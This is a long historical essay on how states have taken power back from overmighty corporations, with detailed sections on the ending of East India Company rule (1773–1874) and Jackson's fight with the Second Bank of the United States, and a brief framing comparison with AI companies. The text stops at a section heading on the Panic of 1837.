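# How states have taken power back from overmighty corporations, and whether they could do it to AI companies

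## What counts as an overmighty company and as taking power back

An overmighty company is one that can defeat, ignore or dictate to the state on matters the state regards as its own. Since the seventeenth century, such companies have included trading companies with armies, a national bank that held the government's money, and oil and telephone monopolies. In several cases the state took the power back by statute, lawsuit, decree or prosecution. Some scholars now compare artificial intelligence (AI) companies with states. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways in which AI firms weaken governments, such as moving abroad to escape a law or keeping the design of their models secret from overseers, as well as ways in which firms and governments strengthen each other.

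The word "overmighty" was in use by the fifteenth century, when the English judge Sir John Fortescue headed a chapter of *The governance of England* with the perils that "ouer myghtye subgettes", meaning great noblemen, could bring upon a king. He wrote that some of them had recently fought the king because they had the greatest incomes and offices in the land, and that they would not have done so otherwise. This explanation fits companies fairly well. A nobleman drew his income from his own estates and held his offices from the crown, and a company may likewise earn some of its power and be granted the rest by the state.

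### Four sources of power

Delegated power is power that a state has granted to a company, such as a monopoly or the right to keep an army. The English East India Company's charters allowed it to make laws, raise troops and, from 1677, mint money.

Market power is the ability to set prices or shut out rivals because customers have few alternatives. Standard Oil divided the United States into sales districts and assigned each to one of its own companies.

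Structural power is influence a company has without lobbying, because the state fears the damage if the company fails, leaves or stops investing. According to *Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014), a single bank blocked the British government's preferred rescue plan during the 2008 banking crisis.

Coercive power is the ability to compel people by force or by disabling what they depend on. The East India Company, for example, had an army of a quarter of a million men by 1815.

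A company that holds power as a privilege from the state can come to claim it as a right. For *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava (2022) read the records of 16,740 meetings of the East India Company's managers and shareholders, held between 1678 and 1795. She found that the Company at first treated its authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament, but began to claim it as its own right after conquering Bengal in 1757. A state can withdraw a privilege by legal order alone as long as the holder agrees that it is a privilege, but a holder with its own revenue and soldiers may not agree.

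A company's structural power depends as much on its alternatives as on the government's fears, because a threat to leave is credible only if the company has somewhere to go. Culpepper and Reinke argue that the big American banks could not defy their regulators in the 2008 bailout because their future income depended on the American market. Their reading differs from the common one, which took the bailout as proof that large banks ran Washington.

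Most people would now call coercion an obsolete source of corporate power. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman conclude that companies lost their independent weight in international affairs, since nobody owns a private aircraft carrier or armoured division. A review of the book in the London Review of Books argues that a company no longer needs its own weapons if its technology can control or subvert those of others, and suggests the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei as a possible example. The review gives no instance of Huawei disabling a weapon, so this is a conjecture about what a company could do, but it shows why the definition has to cover disabling weapons as well as using force.

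### Why size is not the test

Writers on technology companies often compare a firm's value with a country's output. Singh and Reuel, for example, note that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the gross domestic product of many small countries. This compares the price of a claim on all of a firm's future profits with what a country produces in one year. Even a sounder comparison would not show whether the firm could refuse an order from the government of the place where it operates.

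A company can become overmighty without doing anything new if the government's view of its territory changes. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English fur-trading company, was small by most measures, with only sixty agents in the 1670s. It kept a low profile and never asked for government aid. Yet by the 1860s its charter nominally covered a twelfth of the land surface of the globe, with some 13,000 white settlers on it. Politicians in London and Canada began to worry that the United States would move into this thinly settled land, and took direct control. Ideas about who could hold such powers had also changed. In 1600 European rulers commonly shared out the rights of war and lawmaking among trading companies, towns and ship captains, but by the nineteenth century they assumed that these rights belonged to states alone.

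American competition law also declined to make size the test. In *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to dissolve a company that had united most of the leading American steelmakers. It argued that so much power in one firm restrained competition by its mere existence, whatever the firm intended. By four votes to three, the Court refused, holding that the law punishes acts and that neither "mere size" nor "unexerted power" is an offence. The dissenters argued that the combination had been illegal from the start and that the Court should dissolve it as it had dissolved others.

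The definition of an overmighty company depends on what a company *can* do to the state, so it agrees with the majority that size alone is not enough and with the government that unexerted power counts. Including unexerted power makes the definition harder to apply, because an outsider can seldom be sure that a company could defy a government until it has tried. For the same reason, nearly all the historical cases involve power that somebody had already used. A state can usually wait for an overt act before responding to market power, but the first overt act of coercive power may remove the state's ability to respond.

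### Reassertion, regulation and plunder

Reassertion is a state's recovery, by law or by force, of control over a power that a company had been exercising. A review of *Outsourcing Empire* in the history journal Connections describes the East India Company's case as a "unilateral reclaiming of sovereignty". That phrase suits a revoked charter, but it suits less well the American telephone monopoly, which signed a settlement, or Standard Oil, since the United States government had never refined oil. Washington recovered from Standard Oil the power to decide who could enter the oil trade and on what terms.

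Regulation puts conditions on how a company uses its power but doesn't take that power away. A price cap, for example, leaves a monopoly in place. Parliament tightened its oversight of the East India Company in 1773 and 1784, but the Company went on governing Bengal. In 1858 it had to hand India's administration to the British government. Only this last step completed the reassertion of state power, though the earlier ones prepared for it. Most of the measures against AI firms that Singh and Reuel collect, such as audits, fines and export controls, are regulation. A court-ordered breakup, or a rule that forced firms to use government-run data centres, would be closer to reassertion.

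Lawyers draw a related line to decide when a state must compensate an owner. *Expropriation: A Sequel*, published by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, sets out the rules. A state expropriates directly when it takes title to property or seizes it. It expropriates indirectly when it leaves the title alone but destroys all or nearly all of the property's value, or strips the owner of any meaningful control. A rule made in good faith for a public aim, without discrimination and in proportion to that aim, is not expropriation, and the state owes nothing even if the owner loses money. UNCTAD gives the example of a shipping company with thirty vessels, where taking even one ship is expropriation. But if the state bans a polluting type of vessel and so idles five of the thirty, a tribunal may have to weigh the loss against the value of the whole company, and may find no expropriation.

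The legal test for expropriation measures the owner's loss, whereas reassertion concerns who holds the power afterwards. A government that buys a company at full price may recover everything it wanted while its owners lose little, whereas one that confiscates a single ship has expropriated the owner without recovering any meaningful power.

A ruler who seizes a company for himself or his friends also transfers control, so the definition of taking power back needs a condition about purpose. International law requires a taking to serve a public purpose, "as opposed to a purely private gain". This condition is weaker than it sounds because tribunals seldom question a government's stated purpose, but they have done so. An arbitrator found no public purpose when Libya took the oil company BP's assets in retaliation for British policy in the Persian Gulf. In another case, Egypt took land from investors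 in a tourist project and passed it six years later to a public gas company for a pipeline. The tribunal ruled that the later use did not justify the taking.

The purpose of seizing a company is best judged at the time of the seizure, by who will control the business and who will receive its income. Mixed motives are common. When Russia dismantled the oil company Yukos between 2003 and 2007, Yukos's largest oil fields ended up with a state-controlled company, and the same prosecution removed a political opponent of the president. Historians can reasonably describe that as the state taking back power, as plunder, or as both.

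### Three measures of success

One test is whether the legal act took effect. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the American steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court struck the order down within two months.

Who appoints the managers, whose orders the staff follow, and whether the former owners can still stop the work are better evidence of whether control has moved than a change of title or letterhead. When a court broke up Standard Oil, the same shareholders at first owned all the successor companies, which is why economists still argue about how much the breakup changed.

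Another test is whether the result lasted twenty years. Iran's nationalization of its oil industry in 1951 fails, because by 1954 a consortium of Western companies was running the fields again. Twenty years is an arbitrary line, but it outlasts most governments and gives the former owners time to attempt a return. In wartime seizures the government means to give the business back, so the test is whether the state could still make such a seizure again twenty years later.

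### The legal forms

A *charter* is a grant by the state that creates a company and sets its privileges, often for a limited number of years. When the term runs out, the state can end the arrangement by not renewing the charter. Most companies today are formed by routine registration under a general law, with no expiry date, so a government can't end them this way.

In the old American *trust*, the shareholders of competing companies handed control of their shares to one committee of trustees, who ran the competitors as a single business. The word "antitrust" comes from the laws against this. A *holding company*, whose business is to own controlling shares in other companies, can also bring competitors under single control. The government's lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court steel case called the holding company "the old trust in corporate form".

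*Divestiture* is the forced separation or sale of part of a company. In merger cases, the American authorities typically require the firms to sell assets or whole divisions to a third party (Antitrust News & Notes, 2011). According to *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, officials like divestiture because the separated business has its own motive to compete, so in principle nobody has to supervise it.

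A *consent decree* is a settlement of a government lawsuit that a court approves and enforces. The company avoids a trial and a finding that it broke the law, but a judge can punish it if it breaks the terms. The law firm Haug Partners' *U.S. Merger-Clearance Update* (2025) notes that such a decree may contain structural remedies, behavioural remedies or both. Structural remedies change what a company owns, and behavioural remedies restrict what it does.

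*Nationalization* is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, with or without payment. Lawyers often use "expropriation" for the same thing. When they distinguish the two, nationalization usually means taking a whole industry, and expropriation means taking a particular firm or property, which the state may then pass to another private operator.

*Compensation* is the payment to the former owner. Many treaties require it to be prompt, adequate and effective, and tribunals commonly base it on fair market value. After decolonization, many new states insisted on "appropriate" payment, meaning less than full payment. According to UNCTAD, a state that seizes a company outright and pays nothing may well be acting unlawfully, but it holds the business while the claim goes through arbitration.

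### The cases

The last column of the table names the substitute operator, meaning whoever took over the company's work. The dates cover the struggle over control, not the company's earlier history.

| Date | Company | Source of its power | Instrument | Who ran the business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1773–1874 | East India Company | Delegated, then also coercive | Acts of Parliament that limited and then ended company rule | The British government, with many of the Company's own officials |
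| 1832–1836 | Second Bank of the United States | Delegated and structural | Veto of a new charter; removal of federal deposits | State-chartered banks, which received the deposits |
| 1906–1911 | Standard Oil | Market | Dissolution by court order | Its former subsidiaries, at first under the same shareholders |
| 1974–1984 | AT&T (the Bell System) | Market, under regulators' protection | Consent decree requiring divestiture | Seven regional companies for local calls; AT&T for long distance |
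| 1998 onwards | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Market | Antitrust suits in which the government sought a breakup | The same companies |
| 1917–1952 | American railroads, factories and steel mills | Structural | Temporary possession by presidential order | Mostly the existing managers, under federal officials |
| 1945–1950s | IG Farben (German chemicals); the zaibatsu (Japanese family-controlled business groups) | Market, with close ties to the wartime state | Orders of the occupying powers | Successor firms such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst; the groups' former member companies |
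| 1938–1980 | Foreign oil companies in Mexico, Iran and the Arab oil states | Delegated (concessions) and structural | Nationalization | State oil companies; in Iran, a Western consortium from 1954 |
| 2003–2007 | Yukos | Structural, with money spent on politics | Prosecution, tax claims and forced sale | Rosneft, a state-controlled oil company |

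## Ending delegated rule: the East India Company, 1773–1874

A state revokes delegated rule when it passes laws to take back governing powers it had granted to a company. Unlike a state that expropriates an owner, it claims that the powers were always its own. The British Parliament took back the East India Company's powers in stages between 1773 and 1858, and dissolved what was left of the Company in 1874.

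### How a trader came to tax, judge and make war

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 to trade with Asia. The voyage took about five months each way, so the Company's agents had to keep order and settle quarrels without waiting for London. The first charter gave the Company the power to make laws. In 1661 it gained the right to raise troops and to make peace with non-Christian rulers. A few years later Charles II gave it Bombay. A charter of 1726 added courts at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta.

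Governments charged for these privileges. Ilbert's *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, lists the prices. In 1698 Parliament gave trading rights to a group of investors who lent the state £2 million, and the old Company soon had to merge with them. The merged Company lent another £1.2 million in 1707, £200,000 for an extension in 1730 and more than £1 million for another in 1744. The government then owed the Company over £4 million, so it had little reason to quarrel with it.

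The Company's Indian army began in 1748, when it raised a small force to defend Madras against the French. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of much of India, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company took the money and controlled the army, but at first left criminal justice to a puppet nawab. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, set up a civil and a criminal court in each district. By then the Company's powers came from English charters, a Mughal grant and its own conquests. Parliament could plausibly revoke the charters, but the Company's other powers had not come from Parliament.

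### From privilege to right

Srivastava used the Company's minutes from 1750 to 1775 to count how often its sovereignty was on the directors' agenda. Because the word "sovereignty" was not used consistently, she looked for claims about the Company's rights. The count rose around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies and again after the grant of the *diwani*, and it was highest in 1773. She argues that peace talks made the Company spell out what it held and by whose authority, and that it came to believe what it said. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, without mentioning its charter.

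The change was not this clear-cut. The count peaked in the year when Parliament was threatening the Company with a hostile bill, which gave the directors reason to talk about rights whatever they believed. A petition of 1783 went back to "rights and privileges". As early as 1689, the directors had written that revenue must make them "a nation in India". Still, by the 1770s both the directors and their officials in India were resisting Parliament with arguments that didn't depend on Parliament's permission.

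### The bailout of 1773

Shareholders expected a fortune from the Bengal revenue. Within two years they had pushed the dividend from 6 to 12½ per cent, and in 1767 Parliament demanded a share, £400,000 a year, in return for letting the Company keep its territory. Both demands were mistaken, because the Company's employees were growing rich while the Company was heading for bankruptcy. A Commons committee later traced nearly £6 million in gifts from Bengal's princes and other Indians between 1757 and 1766. By then the Company owed more than £6 million and supported an army of about 30,000. A war in the south and the Bengal famine of 1770 brought on the crisis. In July 1772 the directors found they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save them.

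The loan was £1.4 million at 4 per cent, according to Ilbert, who took the figure from the Act that made it. Until it had repaid the loan, the Company could pay a dividend of no more than 6 per cent and had to show its accounts to the Treasury every half-year. The Act also barred a dividend above 7 per cent until the Company had reduced its bond debt to £1.5 million, which may be why Srivastava gives £1.5 million as the size of the loan.

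The directors threatened to refuse the money. They objected most to losing control of appointments, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for officials there to start and finish a war. Parliament passed the *Regulating Act* of 1773 anyway, on the stated grounds that the charter powers had proved too weak to prevent abuses. The Act made Hastings the first governor-general, with a council of four, for five years. During that term only the king could remove them, and only if the directors asked him to. Afterwards the Company regained control of the appointments.

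The Commons had also resolved in 1773 that the Company's territory and its civil and military powers belonged by right to the state. North did not press this claim, because he relied on the Company's monopoly to bring Indian money to Britain. Parliament therefore began to supervise the government of Bengal without settling who owned Bengal.

### Fox, Pitt and the trial of Hastings

In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox tried to take over the Company's government in one step. His India Bill would have put seven commissioners named by Parliament in charge of the Company and its appointments. The directors protested that he was seizing their property. Many members of Parliament worried more that Fox's party could use the well-paid posts in India to buy itself a permanent majority. The Commons passed the bill, but George III let it be known that he would treat any peer who voted for it as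 an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the ministry.

William Pitt, the next prime minister, succeeded in 1784 with a more modest reform. His India Act created a six-member Board of Control to supervise the Company's political business. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also forbade the Company to pursue schemes of conquest in India, but this had little effect, and its forces conquered Mysore in 1799.

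In 1786 the parliamentarian Edmund Burke began an impeachment of Hastings, who had returned from India the year before. At the trial, which ran in the House of Lords from 1788 to 1795, Burke read out a statement in which Hastings had traced his rights over the territory of Benares to Mughal law and custom and denied that they came from any Act of Parliament. Burke answered that Parliament had never delegated absolute power, and that Hastings was claiming the authority of the sovereign who was calling him to account. The Lords acquitted Hastings, but Burke had made a governor-general answer to Parliament for seven years for his conduct in India.

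### Losing the trade before the government

From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for about twenty years at a time, and it took something away at each renewal. The 1813 Act ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, leaving it a monopoly only of the tea and China trades. The Act also stated that the Company held its territories without prejudice to the "undoubted sovereignty" of the Crown, which settled the question North had avoided forty years earlier. After that the directors could hardly argue that India was theirs, though they could still argue that they governed it well.

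In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopoly and ordered it to wind up its commercial business, but left it governing India. Lord Palmerston later called this the wrong way round, since he would have expected Parliament to remove the Company's political functions and let it keep trading. But ending the trade first helped the state. Shareholders now received a fixed dividend that did not depend on how India was governed, so they had much less to lose when the state took over governing it.

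In 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's rule without an end date. The Company would hold its territories in trust for the queen until Parliament decided otherwise, so ministers no longer had to wait for a charter to expire. The Crown also gained the right to appoint a third of the directors, and posts in the Indian civil service were opened to competition. This weakened the objection that had defeated Fox's bill, since ministers could no longer give these posts to their friends.

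### The argument of February 1858

In May 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the mutiny grew into a rising across much of northern India. British forces were still fighting it on 12 February 1858, when Palmerston, the prime minister, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill transferring the government of India to the Crown. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, he objected to what people called the double government, but said that he meant no hostility to the Company and did not accuse it of "any delinquency".

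Under this system the Company's directors, elected by its shareholders, conducted Indian business from Leadenhall Street, and the Board of Control supervised them from Westminster. An important despatch could cross London several times while each office altered the other's draft. The directors appointed the governor-general with the Crown's approval but could recall him on their own. Yet when something went wrong, the Commons blamed ministers. Palmerston gave the example of hiring ships to carry troops to India, which most members assumed the government had done, though it was the Company's business. He argued that ministers should control whatever Parliament held them responsible for. He also argued that Indian princes would respect a queen far more than a company of merchants, and that the effect would be worth a large reinforcement of troops.

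Thomas Baring, a banker and member of Parliament, moved an amendment to delay the change. He asked which of the government's measures the Company had obstructed, and Palmerston's speech contained no example. The troopships showed only that members were confused about who was responsible. Baring also asked whether the governor-general or the commander in India had said that the queen's name would help, and he warned that Indians might take a change of ruler during a rising to mean the end of religious toleration. Palmerston had promised that the change would affect only the offices in London. Baring replied that twelve of the Company's eighteen directors were independent of the Crown, whereas ministers would choose all eight members of Palmerston's new council.

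The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior official at the Company's London headquarters, drafted its petition to Parliament in its defence. According to Hansard, the Company said in the petition that it had won India at its own expense and governed it for a century at no cost to the British Treasury. According to The Victorian Web, Mill pointed out that Britain had lost its American colonies under Parliament's direct control. He also credited the Company's policy of leaving Indian religions alone with keeping the princes and most of the population loyal during the mutiny.

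Mill was right that British taxpayers had paid little, but this was because Indian taxpayers had paid instead. His claim was also out of date by February 1858. About a week before Palmerston spoke, the Commons heard, according to Hansard, that the Company had nearly exhausted the £6.8 million in cash, securities and borrowing powers it had drawn on to meet the emergency.

### Three bills and a transfer of staff

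The Commons backed Palmerston by a large majority, but his government fell within days over an unrelated bill. The next ministry proposed that voters in several large cities elect part of the council for India, but dropped the plan after much ridicule. Lord Stanley then brought in a third bill, which created a council of fifteen, seven of them chosen by the outgoing directors. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that new men working new machinery would be a risk. Letting the directors choose some of the council also limited the number of posts the Crown could fill. In July the Company petitioned the Lords to hear its lawyers against the bill. Hansard records that even Lord Shaftesbury, who presented the petition, said he disagreed with it.

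*An Act for the better Government of India* became law in the UK on 2 August 1858. It gave the Company's powers to a secretary of state, a minister who sat in the cabinet and answered to Parliament. The Crown received the Company's territories, property, treaties, contracts, lawsuits and records. The London clerks became the minister's staff, and everyone who held a post in India kept it, with the same pay and pension rights. The directors' existing orders stayed in force. The British state took over the existing operator and put a minister in charge, so it did not need to find a substitute.

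The army was harder to transfer, because legal control did not ensure that the soldiers would stay. Palmerston had said in February that any of the Company's soldiers who disliked the change should in justice receive their discharge. The Act put the Company's forces under the Crown on their old terms of pay and service, but it gave no right to leave. In 1859 many of the Company's European soldiers protested that they had enlisted to serve the Company and that nobody could hand them to another employer without their consent. They wanted a discharge or a new enlistment bounty, and did not try to put the Company back in power. The authorities gave way, and about ten thousand trained men took a discharge and a passage home. The government later merged the remaining European troops into the British army.

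### Paying off the shareholders

Parliament had settled the price of the Company in 1833. According to Ilbert, shareholders were to receive £10 10s a year on every £100 of stock, or £630,000 a year on the total capital of £6 million. The government could end these payments by paying £100 for every £5 5s of annual income, which came to £200 for each £100 of stock and £12 million in all. In return the Company gave up its commercial assets to the government of India. In a resolution put to them in April 1833 and printed in The Gazette, the shareholders asked for a reserve fund large enough to pay off the stock after forty years, and for the right to demand their money if Parliament took India from them.

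The 1858 Act kept the shareholders' dividends and the Company's debts charged to Indian revenues. The Company survived as a small office that kept the share register and paid dividends. The UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* set 30 April 1874 as the last day of the dividend and allowed the minister to offer shareholders other securities in exchange. The Company's legal existence ended on 1 June 1874 (Robins 2012, *The Corporation That Changed the World*). The shareholders had good reason to accept the loss of their empire quietly, because they had drawn about £25 million in dividends over roughly forty years and also got their capital back at the end.

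### Whether the rising was necessary

Some evidence suggests that the transfer could not have happened without the rising of 1857. Four years earlier, Parliament had looked closely at the double government, heard it attacked, and renewed it. Palmerston told the Commons that governments tend to notice bad arrangements in an emergency, and compared the Indian system with the army departments that ministers had reorganized only during the Crimean War. The rising also wrecked the Company's finances and destroyed most of its largest army.

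Other evidence suggests that there was little left to transfer. By 1858 the Company had no trade, and it held its territories in trust for the queen. Stanley repeated the common view that the minister at the Board of Control already decided secret business on his own. Palmerston said that India would notice only a new signature on its despatches. But he had an interest in making the change sound small. Baring fairly answered that the directors could still recall a governor-general, and that most of them did not depend on the government for their seats.

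The rising best explains why the transfer came in 1858, and the earlier Acts explain why it was so easy. Without the rising, Parliament would probably have left the double government alone for some years. But if the same rising had happened in 1772, ministers would have faced directors who claimed India as their own, and would have had no department in London ready to run it and no agreed price for the shares. Distance also helped the state throughout, because the Company's army was in India while its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, within reach of Parliament and the courts.

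Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, attribute the decline of "company-states" in general (companies that also governed) to two causes. Misrule led governments to separate public from private power more sharply, and by the nineteenth century states no longer needed companies to rule for them. Srivastava adds that the Company's claim to rule in its own right had alarmed Parliament as much as its misgovernment did. Her records stop in 1795, so they are much more relevant to the Acts of 1773 and 1784 than to 1858, when the Company was asking only to keep the governing role that Parliament had given it.

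### What the change did for Indians

The Crown kept Bengal, which the Company had won from an Indian ruler, though the British state could say that it had taken back its own power. The 1858 Act gave Indians no vote and no reserved seat on the new council, which sat in London. Any subject born under the queen's rule, in principle including Indians, could sit the civil service examination, but it took place in London, and no Indian passed it until 1863. In November 1858 the queen promised in a proclamation to respect Indian religions, keep the Company's treaties with the princes and admit qualified Indians to office.

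Indians gained some protection on paper. The minister could not spend Indian revenue on wars beyond the frontier without Parliament's consent, except to repel an invasion or in a similar emergency, and he had to lay accounts before Parliament every year. But Indian taxpayers now paid his salary and those of his council, as well as the shareholders' dividend. The government of India now answered to a Parliament that British manufacturers could lobby and that Indians in India could not vote for. In 1882, after years of pressure from those manufacturers, the Indian government abolished every import duty except those on salt and liquor.

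## Refusing a charter and moving public money: Jackson and the Second Bank

While Parliament took away the East India Company's privileges gradually, over several charter renewals, President Andrew Jackson used a single renewal to end the Second Bank of the United States, by far the country's largest bank. He vetoed its new charter in 1832 and began moving the government's money out a year later, when the old charter still had more than two years to run.

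### What the Bank did

Congress chartered the Bank in 1816 for twenty years. The government had come out of the War of 1812 heavily in debt, and many banks had stopped paying coin for their notes. The Bank was mostly a private business, though the government owned a fifth of its $35 million of stock and the president appointed five of its twenty-five directors. According to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*, the Bank held the government's deposits, made its payments and helped it borrow. It also issued banknotes and lent to businesses and farmers, eventually through twenty-five branches.

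Much of the country's other paper money came from state banks, which were private banks chartered by a state government. A state bank's note was a promise to pay gold or silver coin. People paid customs duties and other federal charges with these notes and with cheques, and the government's collectors deposited them at the Bank. This made the Bank a creditor of state banks all over the country. If it presented their notes for payment quickly, they lost coin and had to lend less, and if it held the notes back, they could lend more. Sylla's *Jackson and Biddle Exonerated?* contrasts this with the Federal Reserve, today's central bank, which holds other banks' reserves and so controls them by owing them money.

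The Bank's control over other banks depended on holding the government's account. Hammond (1956) points out that the Treasury was the largest depositor in the economy and that its receipts gave the Bank a constant supply of claims on other banks. Whoever decided where the Treasury kept its money could take away most of this power.

### Who wanted it gone

The Bank made enemies early. Its first president lent too much and then cut back too fast. His successor demanded so much coin from the state banks that many went bankrupt, which deepened the depression that followed the Panic of 1819. Nicholas Biddle took over in 1823 and ran the Bank well, and hostility to it faded.

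Hammond argues that by the time Jackson took office in 1829, the strongest resentment of the Bank came from businessmen in the eastern cities. New York's merchants paid their customs duties with cheques on New York banks, and the Bank, based in Philadelphia, then collected coin from those banks. Jackson, by contrast, distrusted all banks and all paper money, partly because he had once sold land for notes that became worthless. In Hammond's account, advisers with business interests steered this dislike towards the one bank that restrained the others. The campaign against the Bank therefore had the support of both people who wanted less credit and people who wanted more.

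### The early application and the veto

In December 1829 Jackson told Congress that the Bank was unconstitutional and had failed to provide a sound currency. Biddle answered with a national publicity campaign. Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* cites estimates that between early 1830 and July 1832 the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing and lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to congressmen. Biddle also sent agents to the Pennsylvania and New York legislatures, some with money for bribes. The Bank's defenders replied that an editor or congressman with good security had as much right to a loan as anyone else. They could also point out that Jackson's party had its own publicity machine in the Post Office. Still, the Bank was lending to the people who would vote on its charter, so Jackson's complaint about its political power had some basis.

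Biddle applied to renew the charter in January 1832, four years before it expired and the year Jackson stood for re-election. Congress passed the bill, and Jackson vetoed it on 10 July.

His message to the Senate, printed as *Jackson's Veto of the Second Bank*, first objected to the price of the new charter. Private investors held $28 million of the Bank's stock. Jackson estimated that the new charter would raise its market value to at least $42 million and that the monopoly was worth $17 million, but the Bank would pay only $3 million for it over fifteen years. Other investors had offered the government better terms, but the bill shut them out. Foreigners held more than $8 million of the stock, and a few hundred mostly rich Americans held the rest. Jackson also argued that some of the Bank's powers violated the Constitution and the rights of the states. The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank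 in 1819, but a president can veto a bill on grounds that a court has rejected.

The Bank's supporters also appealed to its structural power, warning that if it had to close, it would call in its loans and cause widespread distress. Jackson replied that it had ample time to wind up its business, and that if it caused distress anyway, "the fault will be its own". He added that the warning would carry as much weight at every later renewal, so if Congress accepted it once, the Bank would last for ever. This is a good argument against putting off a decision, because customers are unlikely to depend less on a company after another fifteen years. But Jackson's answer about the distress only assigned blame for it, and he offered no plan for limiting it. He acknowledged that a national bank was useful and said he would have liked one without the objectionable powers, but he did not say who would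 restrain the state banks in the meantime.

The Bank's supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Biddle thought the veto message so poor that he distributed copies of it himself. In the autumn Jackson beat Henry Clay, who supported the Bank, by 219 electoral votes to 49, and took the result as a mandate to destroy the Bank.

### Moving the deposits

The Bank would still hold the government's money until its charter expired, and it would have time to win over a later Congress, so Jackson decided to put the money elsewhere. The order had to come from the secretary of the Treasury. Secretary Louis McLane opposed the plan, and Jackson moved him to the State Department. The next secretary, William Duane, refused to give the order or resign, and Jackson dismissed him in September 1833. Attorney General Roger Taney replaced him and gave the order.

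The deposits came to about $10 million. By the end of the year most of the money had gone to state banks with ties to Jackson's party. His opponents called them "pet banks". Taney expected the Bank to retaliate by demanding coin from these banks, so he gave them drafts on the Bank that they could use to demand coin in return. The Senate censured Jackson for the removal, the only time it has censured a president, but it could not bring the money back without the House, which supported him.

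Jackson's veto left the Bank with all its powers until 1836, but removing the public deposits cut off the supply of state banks' notes and cheques that gave it control over those banks. Jackson removed the deposits without a new law or a lawsuit.

### Biddle's contraction

Biddle announced that the Bank would lend less and call in loans rather than try to replace the lost money with private deposits or new capital. The Bank raised its interest rates, insisted on prompt repayment and demanded coin for the state banks' notes it held. State banks and merchants then pressed their own borrowers, and farmers and manufacturers had to repay their debts, cut production or both. The slump lasted from the autumn of 1833 to the summer of 1834.

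The Bank had to cut its lending somewhat, because it had lost deposits equal to more than a quarter of its capital and had to prepare to close in 1836. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, its board agreed unanimously to the cuts to protect the Bank and its investors. But Hill reports that Biddle also hoped the hardship would turn the public against Jackson and force him to return the deposits, perhaps even to accept a new charter. Campbell calls Biddle's conduct both understandable and vindictive. Politics seems to have mattered a good deal, because the board went back to normal lending when Congress adjourned in the summer of 1834 without passing a charter, although the deposits had not returned and the closing date was nearer.

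The plan failed because the public could see who was calling in the loans. When a committee came to the White House in the spring of 1834 to ask for relief, Hammond quotes Jackson as answering, "Come not to me, sir! Go to the monster." Biddle wanted to prove that the country could not do without the Bank, but his campaign also showed that one private banker could bring on a slump while trying to change the government's policy, as Jackson had been saying. Merchants, sympathetic governors and some of the Bank's own directors turned against him. In April 1834 the House voted that the Bank ought not to have a new charter and that the deposits should stay where they were. Later that year the Whigs, the new party of Jackson's opponents, lost heavily in the congressional elections.

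Structural power works best when the threat goes unspoken. Once Biddle began causing the damage, Jackson had less reason to give in, because he had already suffered much of the harm he risked by refusing. Biddle also had no better offer elsewhere. Like the American banks in the 2008 bailout, his bank depended on the government it was defying, since only Congress could give it a national charter.

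### The charter runs out

The Bank's federal charter expired in March 1836. An expiring charter helps the state because the company needs a new law, which its opponents only have to block. Jackson needed the support of just over a third of one chamber to sustain his veto. He did not have to prove in court that the Bank had broken the law. He also owed its shareholders nothing for the lost privileges, because Congress had granted them for only twenty years.

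But the Bank lost only its federal privileges when its charter expired, and the company continued to operate. In February 1836 Pennsylvania gave it a state charter, and it kept the same $35 million of capital and many of the same staff. Biddle speculated in cotton, marketed state governments' bonds in Europe and bought shares in southern banks whose capital was backed by mortgages on enslaved people. The successor bank stopped paying coin in 1839 and closed for good in February 1841.

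Hammond saw this as the ruin of a capable central banker whom politics had pushed into a business he did not understand. Campbell is more critical, describing how Biddle and his colleagues borrowed from the bank without going through official channels. That conduct partly supports Jackson's view that the Bank gave too much power to a few men whom voters could not remove.

### Where the power went

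Congress created no institution comparable to the Second Bank until the Federal Reserve in 1913. It could have replaced the bank sooner, as it had replaced the First Bank of the United States within five years of that bank's charter lapsing in 1811. According to the Richmond Fed, Congress extended the Federal Reserve's charter indefinitely in 1927, so it could no longer close its own central bank by letting the charter expire.

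The result is much less clear when judged by who held the power afterwards. The government could again choose where to keep its money. But the Bank had restrained the state banks as their creditor, and nobody took over that work when the state banks received the government's deposits. Taney's own bank in Baltimore was among the first to benefit. David Henshaw, a banker who led Jackson's party in Massachusetts, had proposed a new and larger national bank, but Congress never chartered one. Hammond concludes that state bankers and New York's financiers won the Bank War, and that Jackson, who hated paper money, left the country with more of it and of worse quality.

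Losing that restraint had a cost. Sylla describes work by the economic historian Stanley Engerman, who found that from about 1834 Americans began to hold more of their money as coin, a sign that they trusted banks less. Paper money costs almost nothing to make, but a country has to give up goods to get the metal for coin. Engerman put the extra cost at 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of national output in the 1840s and 1850s. Banking panics also became more frequent after 1837.

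### Whether Jackson caused the Panic of 1837

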